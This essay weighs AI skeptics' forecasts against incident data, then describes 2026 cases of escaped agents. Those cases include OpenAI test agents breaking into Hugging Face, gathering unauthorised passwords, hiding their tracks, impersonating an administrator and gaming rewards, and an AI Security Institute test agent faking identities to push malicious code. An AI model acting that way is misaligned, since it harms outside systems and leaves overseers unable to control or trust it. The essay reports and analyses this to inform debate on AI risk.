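The AI Incident Database's annual total grew by a factor of about 2.4 between 2023 and 2025. If use quadrupled over that period and the share of harms recorded stayed the same, harm per use fell by about 40 percent. If use only doubled and the share recorded fell by half, harm per use grew by a factor of 2.4. The figures for use and the share recorded are invented, and the real ones are mostly unavailable because companies seldom publish how many people use a system for a given purpose.

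The share of incidents recorded has probably changed too, but the direction is unknown. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, told Booth that part of the rise reflects greater media attention to AI. He also said that journalists cover only some of the harm and that people submit only some of the coverage. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI, says that individual failures stop being news as AI becomes routine, which would lower the share recorded. It says this growing underreporting probably far outweighs the extra attention.

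Press coverage also determines whose failures people hear about. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) warns that incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. It links OpenAI to more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent. OpenAI's products may cause more trouble than most, but they also have more users, and reporters are more likely to name a company that readers know. According to Booth, the developer was unknown in more than a third of the incidents since 2023. When a fake advertisement appears on Facebook, the victim can identify Meta but usually can't tell which AI tool made the picture.

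Yearly totals from the AI Incident Database count every entry equally, though one entry can represent a single death and another many thousands of conversations. Mengesha and colleagues searched the database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when a US user sought support. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Both entries from 2024 concerned individual suicides, but only six of the 12 from 2025 concerned individuals. Three others described safety tests, and three were composite accounts, one of which drew on a statement by OpenAI about its users. Because of the composites, the researchers estimated that the 12 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations.

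The three safety tests also show a problem with the rules for inclusion, since an editor following the database's 2026 guide might well have rejected them. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reviewed more than 750 incidents and concluded that some uncertainty about cause, severity and the extent of harm is unavoidable. The OECD also changed its method in the middle of the period. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) notes that incidents can be reported days or months after they happen, so counts for the latest months are always too low.

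Some incidents may never become public. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that the databases contain only what somebody has published or volunteered, while developers can keep detailed records of their systems' failures private. Anthropic announced the 2025 espionage campaign about two months after detecting it, and outsiders probably wouldn't have learned of Claude's role otherwise. New laws help only a little. According to Mengesha and colleagues, California's 2025 law on advanced AI requires a handful of developers to report catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control to the authorities, but it doesn't require anyone to publish the reports. The EU's rules cover more companies but also don't require officials to share the reports they receive.

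Despite these gaps, the record is good evidence that no AI disaster happened by the end of 2025, because everybody would have noticed one. But it is poor evidence of how close anyone came to one, because reporters have little chance of discovering near misses inside AI companies, such as an agent that slipped past its restrictions and did no damage.

### Thirteen forecasts

The table scores the skeptics' main forecasts against what the public knew at the end of 2025. The last column is partly inference, because people who worried about catastrophe disagreed with one another and often said nothing about the smaller question.

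| Forecast | By the end of 2025 | Score | Did people worried about catastrophe expect the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot-related death in 2023 (Marcus, December 2022) | The Belgian suicide; the chatbot's role is plausible but unproven | Hit | Nothing in their view ruled it out |
| Perhaps hundreds or thousands more such cases (Marcus, spring 2023) | A few recorded each year; true number unknown | Untestable | No clear position |
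| AI-written lies will affect elections (Marcus, spring 2023) | Little visible effect in 2024 | Miss | Some did, including Altman |
| Free models will not bring a wave of effective disinformation (Narayanan and Kapoor, March 2023) | Propagandists gained little, as far as anyone measured | Hit | Some feared the opposite |
| Agents may have drastic security consequences (Marcus, May 2023) | An AI-run espionage campaign with unknown damage | Untestable; no date | Yes |
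| People will not build a system they realize is unsafe (LeCun, June 2023) | No agreed way to show what builders realized | Untestable | No |
| Defenders with AI will stay ahead of attackers (LeCun, September 2023) | Most espionage targets held; reports of AI fraud climbed | Partial | Many feared the opposite |
| Language models will not learn to plan (implied by LeCun, September 2023) | Claude did most of the work in multi-step intrusions | Miss | No; they expected rapid improvement |
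| No AGI in 2025 (Marcus, start of 2025) | None | Hit | Mostly yes |
| Agents will stay unreliable outside narrow uses (Marcus, start of 2025) | Largely true | Hit | Largely yes |
| US consumers will have little protection from generative AI (Marcus, start of 2025) | New state laws on advanced AI were narrow | Hit | Many wanted more rules |
| Possibly a large cyberattack with AI's help (Marcus, start of 2025) | About 30 espionage targets and a handful of known intrusions | Partial | Yes |
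| AI will not clearly beat skilled teams at forecasting (Narayanan and Kapoor, April 2025) | No clear lead yet | Untestable so early | No; Alexander saw no such ceiling |

Marcus accounts for eight of the 13 rows because he attached dates to his claims far more often than the others. He deserves some credit for this, since it exposes him to more misses. The most important claims from LeCun, and from Narayanan and Kapoor, had no deadlines, so the record at the end of 2025 is only a weak test of them.

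The five hits are less impressive than they look, because only one, Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast about disinformation, went against what many informed people expected at the time. Altman and Marcus both disagreed with it. That forecast is the best result in the table, but it is not evidence about extinction, because someone can be right that propaganda is hard to distribute and still be wrong about whether people can control a highly capable agent.

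The clearest disagreement between a skeptic and those who feared advanced AI was over whether language models would learn to plan, and LeCun, the skeptic, was wrong. He could object that the attackers had split the espionage work into small tasks, so Claude needed little foresight. But in Anthropic's example, Claude worked for hours between human reviews, which many people in 2023 would have called planning. His mistaken forecast weakens his claim that current systems are too limited to be dangerous.

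The score for Marcus's prediction of many more chatbot deaths depends on the quality of the data. He wrote in 2023 that "perhaps many more, hundreds or thousands" of similar cases would follow because companies were releasing chatbots quickly and with little regulation. The database contains far fewer deaths, but its count is only a minimum. The wide estimate by Mengesha and colleagues is of harmful conversations, most of which presumably did not end in a death.

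Marcus scored himself correct on 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025. He predicted, among other things, that copyright lawsuits would continue, that AI models would still make things up, that few if any radiologists would lose their jobs to AI, and that AI would replace less than 10 percent of the workforce. Nearly all were predictions that something would persist or would not happen within 12 months, and such forecasts are usually right, whoever makes them. They had some value as answers to Elon Musk, who had guessed in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any single person by around the end of 2025, but they are much less useful against someone who expected dangerous AI in 2030.

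Marcus also admitted that he had been "flat out wrong about investors", having doubted that OpenAI would raise another large sum, and that he had overstated how disillusioned people would be with AI in 2024. He expected to do worse in 2026 because, he said, the field had become less uniform and more open to new ideas, and so harder to predict.

### How much should an uneventful record change anyone's mind?

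Suppose someone gives a 10 percent probability to C, the view that AI will eventually cause a catastrophe. Let E be a record like that of 2023 to 2025, with hundreds of smaller harms and no catastrophe. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new probability:

P(C | E) = P(C) × P(E | C) / [P(C) × P(E | C) + P(not C) × P(E | not C)]

Here P(E | C) is the probability of such a record if C is true, and P(E | not C) is its probability if C is false. All the numbers that follow are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

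One version of C expects the catastrophe later, perhaps in the 2030s. Under this version, the probability of an uneventful record by 2025 might be 0.80, which allows some chance of an early disaster or a serious warning. Under the rival view, it is 0.95. After three uneventful years, the initial 10 percent probability of C falls to 0.10 × 0.80 / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.080 / 0.935, or about 8.6 percent, a reduction of about a seventh.

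Suppose a different version of the risk view predicted disaster by 2025, so that an uneventful record had a probability of only 0.30. The same facts should then lower a person's estimate from 10 percent to 0.030 / 0.885, or about 3.4 percent. If the record had a probability of 0.95 under both views, the estimate would not change.

Anyone claiming vindication therefore has to specify who predicted what. *AI 2027* and the chief executives surveyed at Yale looked beyond 2025. Their views resemble the first version, so a skeptic can fairly ask for only a small reduction. The uneventful record would bring 10 percent down to 1 percent only if the worried view had given that record a probability of about 9 percent. Few of the people LeCun and Marcus were arguing with had made a prediction that specific.

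A small amount of direct evidence can also outweigh a quiet record. Suppose the results of the 2025 blackmail tests were one and a half times as probable on the worried view as on its rival, regardless of the rest of the record. Multiplying 0.080 by 1.5 gives 0.120, and dividing that by the new total of 0.975 raises the estimate from 8.6 percent to 12.3 percent, above where it began. A skeptic could reply that the results were equally likely on both views because the researchers had left the models few other options.

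The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, published in 2024, describes how 11 skeptics, most of them forecasters with excellent records, spent eight weeks in 2023 working with 11 experts who were worried about AI on their disagreement about extinction. The median skeptic ended with a 0.12 percent probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median worried participant with 20 percent. The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would bring their estimates closer together. The best was whether evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues calculated in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48,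 or by about 5 percent. One reason is that someone who starts at 0.1 percent can't coherently expect to change their estimate much. Another is that the groups cared about different evidence. The skeptics would have learned most from new lethal technologies or demonstrations of AI seeking power, and the worried experts from progress in alignment research. Near-term economic effects and many advances in AI capability did little to divide the groups or bring them closer together.

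## Escaped agents in 2026, as LeCun and Marcus read them

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. This was a loss-of-control incident, meaning that the agents acted outside the limits their operators had set, and the record of 2023 to 2025 contains nothing comparable outside the laboratory. The agents also gathered passwords and access that nobody had given them, which brought the incident closer than earlier ones to the evidence that skeptics in the 2023 forecasting collaboration had said they would learn most from. LeCun said he had "zero concerns". Marcus called for a boycott of generative AI but still dismissed the idea that it would kill everyone.

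### From the Mythos alarm to the Hugging Face break-in

Concern about AI hacking had been growing since April, when the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model alarmed many people. LeCun dismissed that alarm. Three months later, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face while taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws on its own. To measure the agents' full ability, OpenAI had turned off some of the safeguards its public models have. It had not given the agents internet access and had meant most of them to work separately. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

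| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | During training, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for help |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff on call decide that the test can continue |
| July 4–5 | The agents' activity crashes an internal service, and OpenAI's security team steps in |
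| July 8 | OpenAI finishes rebuilding the service; agents are back on the internet the same day |
| July 10–12 | Agents break into Hugging Face and extend their access |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| July 19–21 | OpenAI detects unusual activity, connects it to Hugging Face and says its models were responsible |

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private collections of code, according to Axios. They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including passwords for its security monitoring. OpenAI said the events did not affect its customers' data or its products. It locked away the model mainly responsible, which it had never planned to sell, and postponed some training and the release of its next model,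 Astra. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August.

This evidence is much better than the evidence for the 2025 espionage campaign, which came almost entirely from Anthropic, because the victim had found the intrusion independently and OpenAI allowed outsiders to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) was the work of two employees of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and a contractor for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Ajeya Cotra, who had debated Narayanan in 2025, contributed to it. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI still had not disclosed everything. The AI Incident Database lists the break-in as incident 1604.

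Other companies then found similar cases. Futrelle wrote in The Nation that by mid-September Anthropic had disclosed four break-ins by its agents and Meta one. The Indian Express reported that month that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. After Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had also broken into a German wiki, OpenAI acknowledged the break-in. It also acknowledged that its agents had reached RubyGems, a widely used store of program code. Researchers said the agents had uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages there, but OpenAI called the agents' actions "benign".

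### Did the agents do what they were asked?

LeCun told Forlini on October 1 that the agents had done exactly what people had asked of them. OpenAI's first statement, in July, partly supports him. It described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test and willing to go to extreme lengths for a narrow goal (OpenAI, 2026). On this account, the agents acted like overzealous employees, and the fault lay with whoever had left them a way to escape.

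The fuller account that OpenAI published on August 26, five weeks before LeCun's interview, is harder to reconcile with his view. OpenAI described "dangerous actions that no human directed" and called the agents' behavior misaligned with their assigned tasks. As it worked, one agent wrote that the user had asked it to attack the test's target, not Hugging Face. Another described the attack as "arguably unauthorized". Such written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what causes a model's behavior, but it shows that the agents had enough information to recognize the limits. Some of them stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and passwords that might be useful to the group.

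The break-in did not improve the agents' scores. Most of them already had an answer that OpenAI's grading program would accept. They had read online that the public version of the test also checks how a model found its answer, so they kept looking for a way to pass that check, which OpenAI's version did not include. LeCun can still say that the agents were trying to earn the score OpenAI had set as their goal, but OpenAI clearly did not want them to break in.

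OpenAI's investigation also found that the agents were inclined to look for ways around barriers. A stronger test environment might have kept them in, but it would not have changed that inclination. During one training run, agents increasingly probed and tampered with the systems around them, and sometimes they were rewarded for it. One was supposed to recreate a piece of software but found a way to copy the original instead, and it received a high score. The hardest tasks made the problem worse because the agents seldom gave up. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the break-in.

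### Does "preventable" answer the worry?

LeCun called the incidents "totally preventable" and said the test environments, or sandboxes, were "leaky and horribly designed". He thought many AI companies lacked a basic understanding of cybersecurity. According to Forlini, an OpenAI safety researcher had pointed to the same weakness that week, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also held OpenAI's management responsible.

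The dates support them, since OpenAI had at least two warnings before July and conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In its defense, the agents escaped through a flaw that the software's maker didn't know about, so OpenAI could not have prevented the escape by installing an update. But a test of hacking ability should not depend on one piece of software having no unknown flaws, because the test measures the ability to find them.

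Even if LeCun is right about the cause, his reassurance doesn't follow. An accident is preventable if a competent operator could have avoided it, but people who worry about AI want to know what the actual operators will do. Four of the best-funded AI companies in the world failed to keep their agents out of other people's systems. Suppose, for illustration, that AI companies run 500 risky tests a year and contain the agents in 99 percent of them. Five tests a year would still end in an escape, even if every escape was preventable. A low failure rate may therefore be inadequate if a single failure could be very harmful.

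In Paris in 2023, LeCun argued that people just don't build what turns out to be unsafe, which depends on the people in charge noticing the danger. At OpenAI, one team saw agents using the internet in May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the agents' message board or understand its significance. They repaired the fault they could see and restarted the tests, and the agents got out again the same day. This doesn't cleanly refute LeCun's forecast that people won't build a system they realize is unsafe, because the decision-makers had not realized it. But it makes the forecast much less reassuring, since a large company can have the relevant knowledge and still fail to act on it.

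The outcome of the July break-in gives LeCun a better argument. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, the known damage was limited, and OpenAI tightened its controls. Engineers usually learn to make a technology safe in this way. In Seoul on October 12, he said that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft, as 박 reported. But jets became safe with the help of certification, independent accident investigators and governments that can ground a whole fleet. American AI companies faced little of that. Less than two weeks before LeCun spoke, President Trump had announced an accord under which they would police themselves, according to PBS News' *Trump announces accord signed by top AI companies to 'self-police' development* (2026). Until somebody enforces standards like aviation's, LeCun's comparison supports more concern than he expressed.

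He also said in Seoul that developers can adjust language models so they don't give dangerous answers. That helps when a user asks for something harmful, but it is less relevant to the July break-in, in which nobody asked for the harm and OpenAI had deliberately weakened its models' tendency to refuse.

### What LeCun's exception concedes

In Seoul LeCun exempted mathematics and software development from his claim that AI only reproduces existing knowledge. Results since then show that mathematics is a large exception. In November AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. On December 2 Anthropic posted a proof by its model Claude that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed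 open problems in mathematics as resolved within about six months, during a wave of AI results.

None of this contradicts LeCun, but it makes it hard to claim that language models can only repeat what people know. He could reply that mathematics and software are unusual because a computer can check the answers, which lets a model practice quickly and learn from its mistakes. Physical work gives slower and noisier feedback. In Seoul he argued that language models do not reliably understand physical laws or predict the consequences of actions (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*), which may well be true where robots are concerned.

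But a physical limitation gives little protection against an agent that works entirely inside computers. In July, agents spent days combining several flaws to reach systems they could not enter before, which requires some ability to predict what an action in a network will do. An agent without a body could still kill people by attacking a hospital or an electricity grid. LeCun's argument is stronger against scenarios in which AI has to build factories or weapons without human help, because that probably requires the understanding he thinks language models lack.

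He also expects progress to be gradual and spread over many fields, so that no superhuman AI can suddenly appear and take control. "Gradual" does not describe progress in mathematics in 2026 well. Whether other fields will change as quickly depends largely on how much of the difference is due to mathematical answers being easier to check, which nobody has settled.

### The printing press and the closed door

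In June, before the break-in, LeCun attacked the US government for blocking foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable. At the VivaTech trade fair in Paris, he called the restriction medieval and compared it to banning the printing press to keep people ignorant, according to TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026). "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no," he said. He saw the ban as a tool of power and expected it to have little effect.

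The comparison with books fits an agent less well than it fits a chatbot that explains things. A book can explain how to pick a lock, but it can't go out and try doors. If AI systems are dangerous because they act, governments have a reason to control them that doesn't apply to books.

Still, the July escape partly supported LeCun's position. The agents escaped from a test inside an American company, so a ban on foreign customers would not have stopped them. OpenAI acknowledged that Hugging Face had used its own open-source models to contain and reconstruct the attack, and quoted Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, saying that AI safety needs "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". LeCun had told the Senate in 2023 that defenders would benefit most from widely available AI. In August, however, OpenAI warned that open-source models would soon be about as capable as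 the ones that had escaped. Such models would then be available to careless operators as well as defenders.

LeCun's explanation of why companies issue warnings had changed. In 2025 he had accused Anthropic of seeking rules that would protect it from competitors. In the Fortune interview he called Amodei "completely deluded" and blamed "paranoia" among followers of effective altruism, a philosophical movement long concerned with AI risk. He called their warnings "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". A deluded person is usually sincere, and a company does not knowingly choose terrible marketing. Amodei might be sincere and still want rules that happen to help his company, but LeCun's newer account is much less consistent with a calculated plot.

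### Marcus on catastrophe without extinction

Marcus was far more worried than LeCun. In early September Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance at more than 10 percent within ten years. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus* quotes Marcus's first response, that Coxon was exaggerating what AI would do anytime soon but had given a plausible account of dangerous thinking at two leading companies.

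Marcus (2026) went much further in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, published on September 9. He wrote that AI companies were, by their own admission, doing something extremely dangerous without the public's consent, and that neither they nor the government had a serious plan for reducing the risks. He wanted the companies to stop building, or at least deploying, what he called "incorrigible AI" (AI that people cannot trust or align with human values) until they had better technical and political answers.

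Marcus summed up his position as "my p(doom) is low; my p(dystopia) is high". He still thought people too resilient and too widely scattered to die out, as he had argued in his 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares. But he saw a real risk of catastrophe, such as from pathogens designed with AI, wars started or worsened by AI-generated disinformation, and hacks that destroy critical infrastructure. Any of these could kill many people while leaving most of humanity alive, so his demand for binding rules doesn't depend on AI threatening extinction. Governments regulate aircraft, medicines and nuclear power stations, though none of these is likely to cause human extinction.

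Marcus's diagnosis of the problem is less convincing. He wrote that machines were too unreliable, not "too smart", and that this had been true since ChatGPT appeared in 2022. But a constant level of unreliability can't by itself explain why agents began breaking into companies in 2026. The agents had become more capable. Auto-GPT, which frightened Marcus in 2023, was also unreliable, but it wasn't good enough at hacking to do much damage. Marcus added that people were giving unreliable machines too much power, which is often true. In July, though, OpenAI had withheld internet access from its agents, and they used their own skill to get it.

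His technical remedy, a return to deterministic AI, has a similar gap. Such systems always do the same thing in the same circumstances, and he observed that no search engine or route planner had ever unexpectedly hacked a website. Deterministic systems are easier to test, and a route planner has few ways of causing trouble. But a deterministic system can still pursue the wrong goal. The boat-racing program, which OpenAI also used as an example in its August account, would have been no better aligned if it had behaved identically on every run.

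It is also unclear how well a boycott would work. The model mainly responsible for the July break-in was a research prototype without customers, so consumers could have affected it only by reducing research funding. Marcus seemed aware of the limits, since he called a boycott a last resort. He wrote that he had been optimistic when he testified to the Senate in 2023 but had since lost faith in the government, because nothing substantial had come to a vote. He answered the objection that China would carry on regardless by saying that the United States should make a deal with China, but he didn't explain how either country would check that the other was complying.

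### Did warnings of doom enrich the companies?

The next day Marcus published *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030*, after Coxon had appeared on Cooper's television program. He defended Coxon against false claims about his career and politics, but accused "Doomers", his word for people who expect AI to wipe out humanity, of having made OpenAI and Anthropic richer and more powerful over the past decade. Whenever they warn that AI will kill everyone, he wrote, venture capitalists "toss in billions more". He thought helping these companies might prove to be among the worst things humanity had ever done. He also complained that the safety research Doomers paid for had not solved the core problem.

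The charge has some merit. Fear of AI helped motivate some founders of the leading AI companies, and a technology powerful enough to end the world may sound profitable. But Marcus treated the order of events as evidence that one caused the other. Investors had more ordinary reasons to pay, such as hundreds of millions of users and rapidly growing revenue. Optimists raised money too. AMI Labs, whose founder ridicules the idea of extinction, raised €1 billion in a single day early in 2026, according to TechCentral.ie. To support his claim, Marcus would need evidence that the warnings led investors to pay more than they otherwise would have.

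Marcus and LeCun also disagree about how the warnings affect the industry. LeCun thinks they are terrible marketing and harm the whole industry, while Marcus thinks they have brought it billions. Both effects could be real if the warnings frightened the public and excited investors, but then each man has described only part of the result. Marcus had also used the warnings himself when he opened his case for a boycott with Hubinger's post, which he said made it "time to take action".

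The title of Marcus's September 10 post makes a smaller claim than it may seem to, since many people who fear AI also don't expect everyone to be dead by 2030. Marcus accepted that superintelligent machines would presumably exist one day, and denied only that machines were trying to take over now or would do so soon. He mostly challenged Doomers to explain how a hostile superintelligence would get from winning a war to killing everyone. He said that he had never seen anyone do this well and that they knew nothing about how wars work. His demand is fair, but like his 2025 review, it overlooks harm done as a side effect, which need not resemble a war.

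### Deaths and binding rules

On September 29, the day of the White House accord, Marcus told PBS that self-regulation was "not enough", according to the headline of PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026). The discussion questions in PBS News Hour Classroom's *Should AI companies be allowed to 'self-regulate'?* (2026) indicate that he wanted independent evaluators to examine the technology and considered some of the warnings about AI misguided. Trump argued against stronger controls on the grounds that the United States must not lose its lead over China.

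The July break-in strengthens the case for outside evaluators. OpenAI's employees had seen the warning signs and underestimated them, and an outsider with no deadline might have asked to stop the test. But evaluators would need access to a company's internal tests. Marcus proposed a review before wide release to the Senate in 2023, which would not have helped here because the model was never going to be released.

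A week later Marcus warned on Fox Business that AI would lead to loss of human life and said that the White House's approach was insufficient, as Moriarty (2026) reported in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*. He gave no date or number. The forecast is almost certain to come true, since he already counted the Belgian suicide of 2023 as a chatbot-related death. It is informative only if he meant deaths of a new kind, such as from an attack on infrastructure, which the network's summary said self-policing left vulnerable.

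By October 24 his complaint had broadened. In *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?*, Marcus (2026) listed sexual deepfakes, phishing, disinformation, surveillance and a run of hacks that some people were calling "Black October". He concluded that it was not hard to argue that generative AI had been a net detriment to society, but admitted that its effects on jobs had been milder than some people expected. A list of harms can't establish a net loss, because that requires weighing them against the benefits. He relied mainly on an economist's argument that many of the expected benefits had not appeared.

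### The case against both in The Nation

In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Futrelle argued that the summer gave people reason to be afraid and to regulate aggressively. LeCun rejects both conclusions, while Marcus agrees about regulation and partly agrees about fear.

Futrelle's best evidence against LeCun is the number of cases and how they came to light. One bad sandbox could explain one escape, but similar failures at several companies suggest a common cause. His cockroach comparison works better here than for deepfakes, because OpenAI traced the July break-in partly to rewards for cheating and to agents that would not give up, and other companies train agents in broadly similar ways. Outsiders discovered some incidents before OpenAI acknowledged them, and security researchers alleged that its agents had hit more than two dozen other sites. If a company doesn't know or doesn't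 disclose what its agents have done, nobody can tell whether it is now preventing such incidents.

Futrelle's case against Marcus relies more on what insiders believe. He cited Coxon, Hubinger and two researchers who were leaving Anthropic and Google DeepMind for METR. Marcus answers that people who build AI have no special expertise in how wars, epidemics or governments work. This is a reasonable objection to their estimates of extinction risk. It is a less reasonable objection to their judgment, which Marcus shares, that nobody yet knows how to control the systems, because that question is within their expertise.

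Cotra's assessment, which Futrelle quoted, is harder for Marcus to set aside because she had studied the agents' messages. She wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", by which she meant how closely the break-in resembled a takeover, not how likely one was. The rest of the way may be the hardest part. According to Futrelle's description of the METR report, about 1,200 agents took part and tried to cover up their actions, yet they left tens of thousands of messages. OpenAI found that they got in one another's way. A group that disorganized would struggle against an alert and hostile population, as Marcus would expect.

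Cotra was more concerned about agents becoming better at hiding. She doubted that the next warning would be as clear, because future groups of agents could cover their tracks and companies could play down what they found. LeCun's confidence in gradual progress depends on engineers seeing each failure in time to learn from it. In July OpenAI took 11 days to notice that its agents were back on the internet, even though those agents were not very good at hiding.

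## What Narayanan and Kapoor revised in 2026

LeCun and Marcus mostly used the break-ins to explain what AI companies had got wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor also explained what they had got wrong themselves. On September 14, 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan published an essay of more than 13,000 words about the incidents, which they called their most substantial writing on AI safety since "AI as Normal Technology". They named three mistakes in the 2025 theory:

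- They had paid too little attention to risks that arise while a company is developing and testing a model.
- They had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions to control their agents.
- They had given too little weight to "jaggedness", the unevenness of AI's abilities, and so had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity.

Narayanan and Kapoor added that many of the theory's distinctive claims had held up. In their 2025 guide, they had planned to finish a book on the theory in late 2026, so on that schedule they still had time to include the corrections.

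### The passages they corrected

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that benefits and risks arise "primarily from AI deployment rather than from development", and concluded that the speed of progress in AI methods was not directly relevant to AI's effects on society. Their correction is modestly worded, but it affects this conclusion too. The July break-in happened before anyone had deployed the model. If a model can do harm while its maker is testing it, faster research can bring danger sooner, even if businesses adopt AI as slowly as factories adopted electricity.

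It also affects their account of misalignment, in which a faulty system fails at unimportant jobs before anyone trusts it with important ones. A test of hacking ability reverses that order, because evaluators give a model a dangerous task to find out what it can do. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor considered an agent that escapes and copies itself, but they pictured a little-known deployer losing control of it, whereas the agents in 2026 escaped from the company that built them.

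Narayanan and Kapoor had been confident that market forces would make companies take precautions, predicting that "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense". That argument was always weakest for errors that harm outsiders, and in July the victim was another company. They had already explained such failures in the same essay, writing that industries neglect safety when other people bear the consequences. But they had not expected the leading AI companies to neglect such basic precautions.

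The July events also test Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that a robot that stole paperclips would immediately be shut down and redesigned. OpenAI did lock away the model mainly responsible, but only about two months after one of its teams first saw unauthorized behavior.

The correction about jaggedness applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI could far surpass people at "relatively few" mental tasks. They had also warned that AI did much better on programming tests than in real software engineering, where its effect appeared modest. Both statements may have been accurate for the average task. But the small number of exceptions is not very reassuring if hacking is one of them, because an attacker doesn't need a model that is also good at office work.

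Jaggedness also makes some of the warning signs that Narayanan gave Cotra less useful, because agents could become good at breaking into companies before they could reliably book flights. A shift in cybersecurity in favour of attackers, which he also named, now looks like the better sign.

Another passage from 2025 seems equally open to challenge. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that agents trained by trial and error to maximize a single score over a long period were notorious for misalignment, but they expected such agents to be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous" in open-ended, real-world situations. OpenAI's agents were both ineffective and dangerous, since they broke into another company without improving their scores.

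Narayanan and Kapoor had also written that controlling AI would not require technical breakthroughs. In May 2026 the critique *AI is Not Normal Technology* called this view "deeply wrong". It said their policy conclusions might still be right, but for the opposite reason: AI is not normal, so the West must not slow its work on defense. Narayanan and Kapoor now say that controlling AI agents is not a solved problem and will remain possible only with enough investment. They are "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep pace with AI's abilities. This is more guarded than their 2025 position, though needing steady research is not the same as needing a breakthrough.

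### Did the warning come early enough?

Kapoor and Narayanan think the incidents especially support their continuity hypothesis, that dangerous abilities will cause small harms before they can cause a catastrophe. They wrote that the agents' behavior became widely known while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and incompetent at hiding their traces. They called the public reaction fierce, given how small the harms were, and credited the AI safety community with keeping up pressure on companies. They left open whether the companies would change much as a result.

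The order of events supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recount in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI about two months before they started hacking other companies. Their behavior did not leap suddenly from harmless to catastrophic. But the public received most of these warnings late, which limited their usefulness.

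| Event | When it happened | When the public learned of it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents take over an old German wiki | From May | Early September | More than three months |
| Agents attack RubyGems | Before the Hugging Face break-in | September | About two months or more |
| Agents break into Hugging Face | July 10–12 | July 16; OpenAI's role about July 21 | Less than two weeks |
| Investigators describe the full scale of that break-in | July 10–12 | August 26 | About six weeks |

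The delays matter because continuous progress puts minor harms before serious ones but doesn't guarantee much time between them. Suppose agents become able to do serious harm 12 months after they first do minor harm. If the public learns of the minor harm after three months and governments need another six to pass and enforce a rule, the rule arrives three months before agents can do serious harm. If the gap is only eight months, the rule arrives a month too late, even though progress was continuous.

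Much of the early publicity also came from outside OpenAI, starting with Hugging Face's announcement. Glyn Moody wrote in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Techdirt, 2026) that OpenAI seemed to have known about the wiki many months before the public did. The continuity hypothesis is therefore less reassuring about what a company will disclose than about what its agents will do.

The observation that the agents hid badly has another weakness, because agents that hid well would be missing from the list of known incidents, much as the best deepfakes were probably missing from *WIRED*'s database in 2024. Some of the agents people caught were also fairly good at deception. On May 26, agents on the German wiki began making some of their edits from an account whose name looked identical to an administrator's but had a Cyrillic letter in place of a Latin one.

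Techdirt also quoted an account by the AI Security Institute, a British government body, of an agent that tried to insert malicious code into a public software project during one of the institute's security tests. The agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a real maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered adopting a new identity. It also sent messages to real people, some of them carrying harmful files, which the institute had never seen an agent do before.

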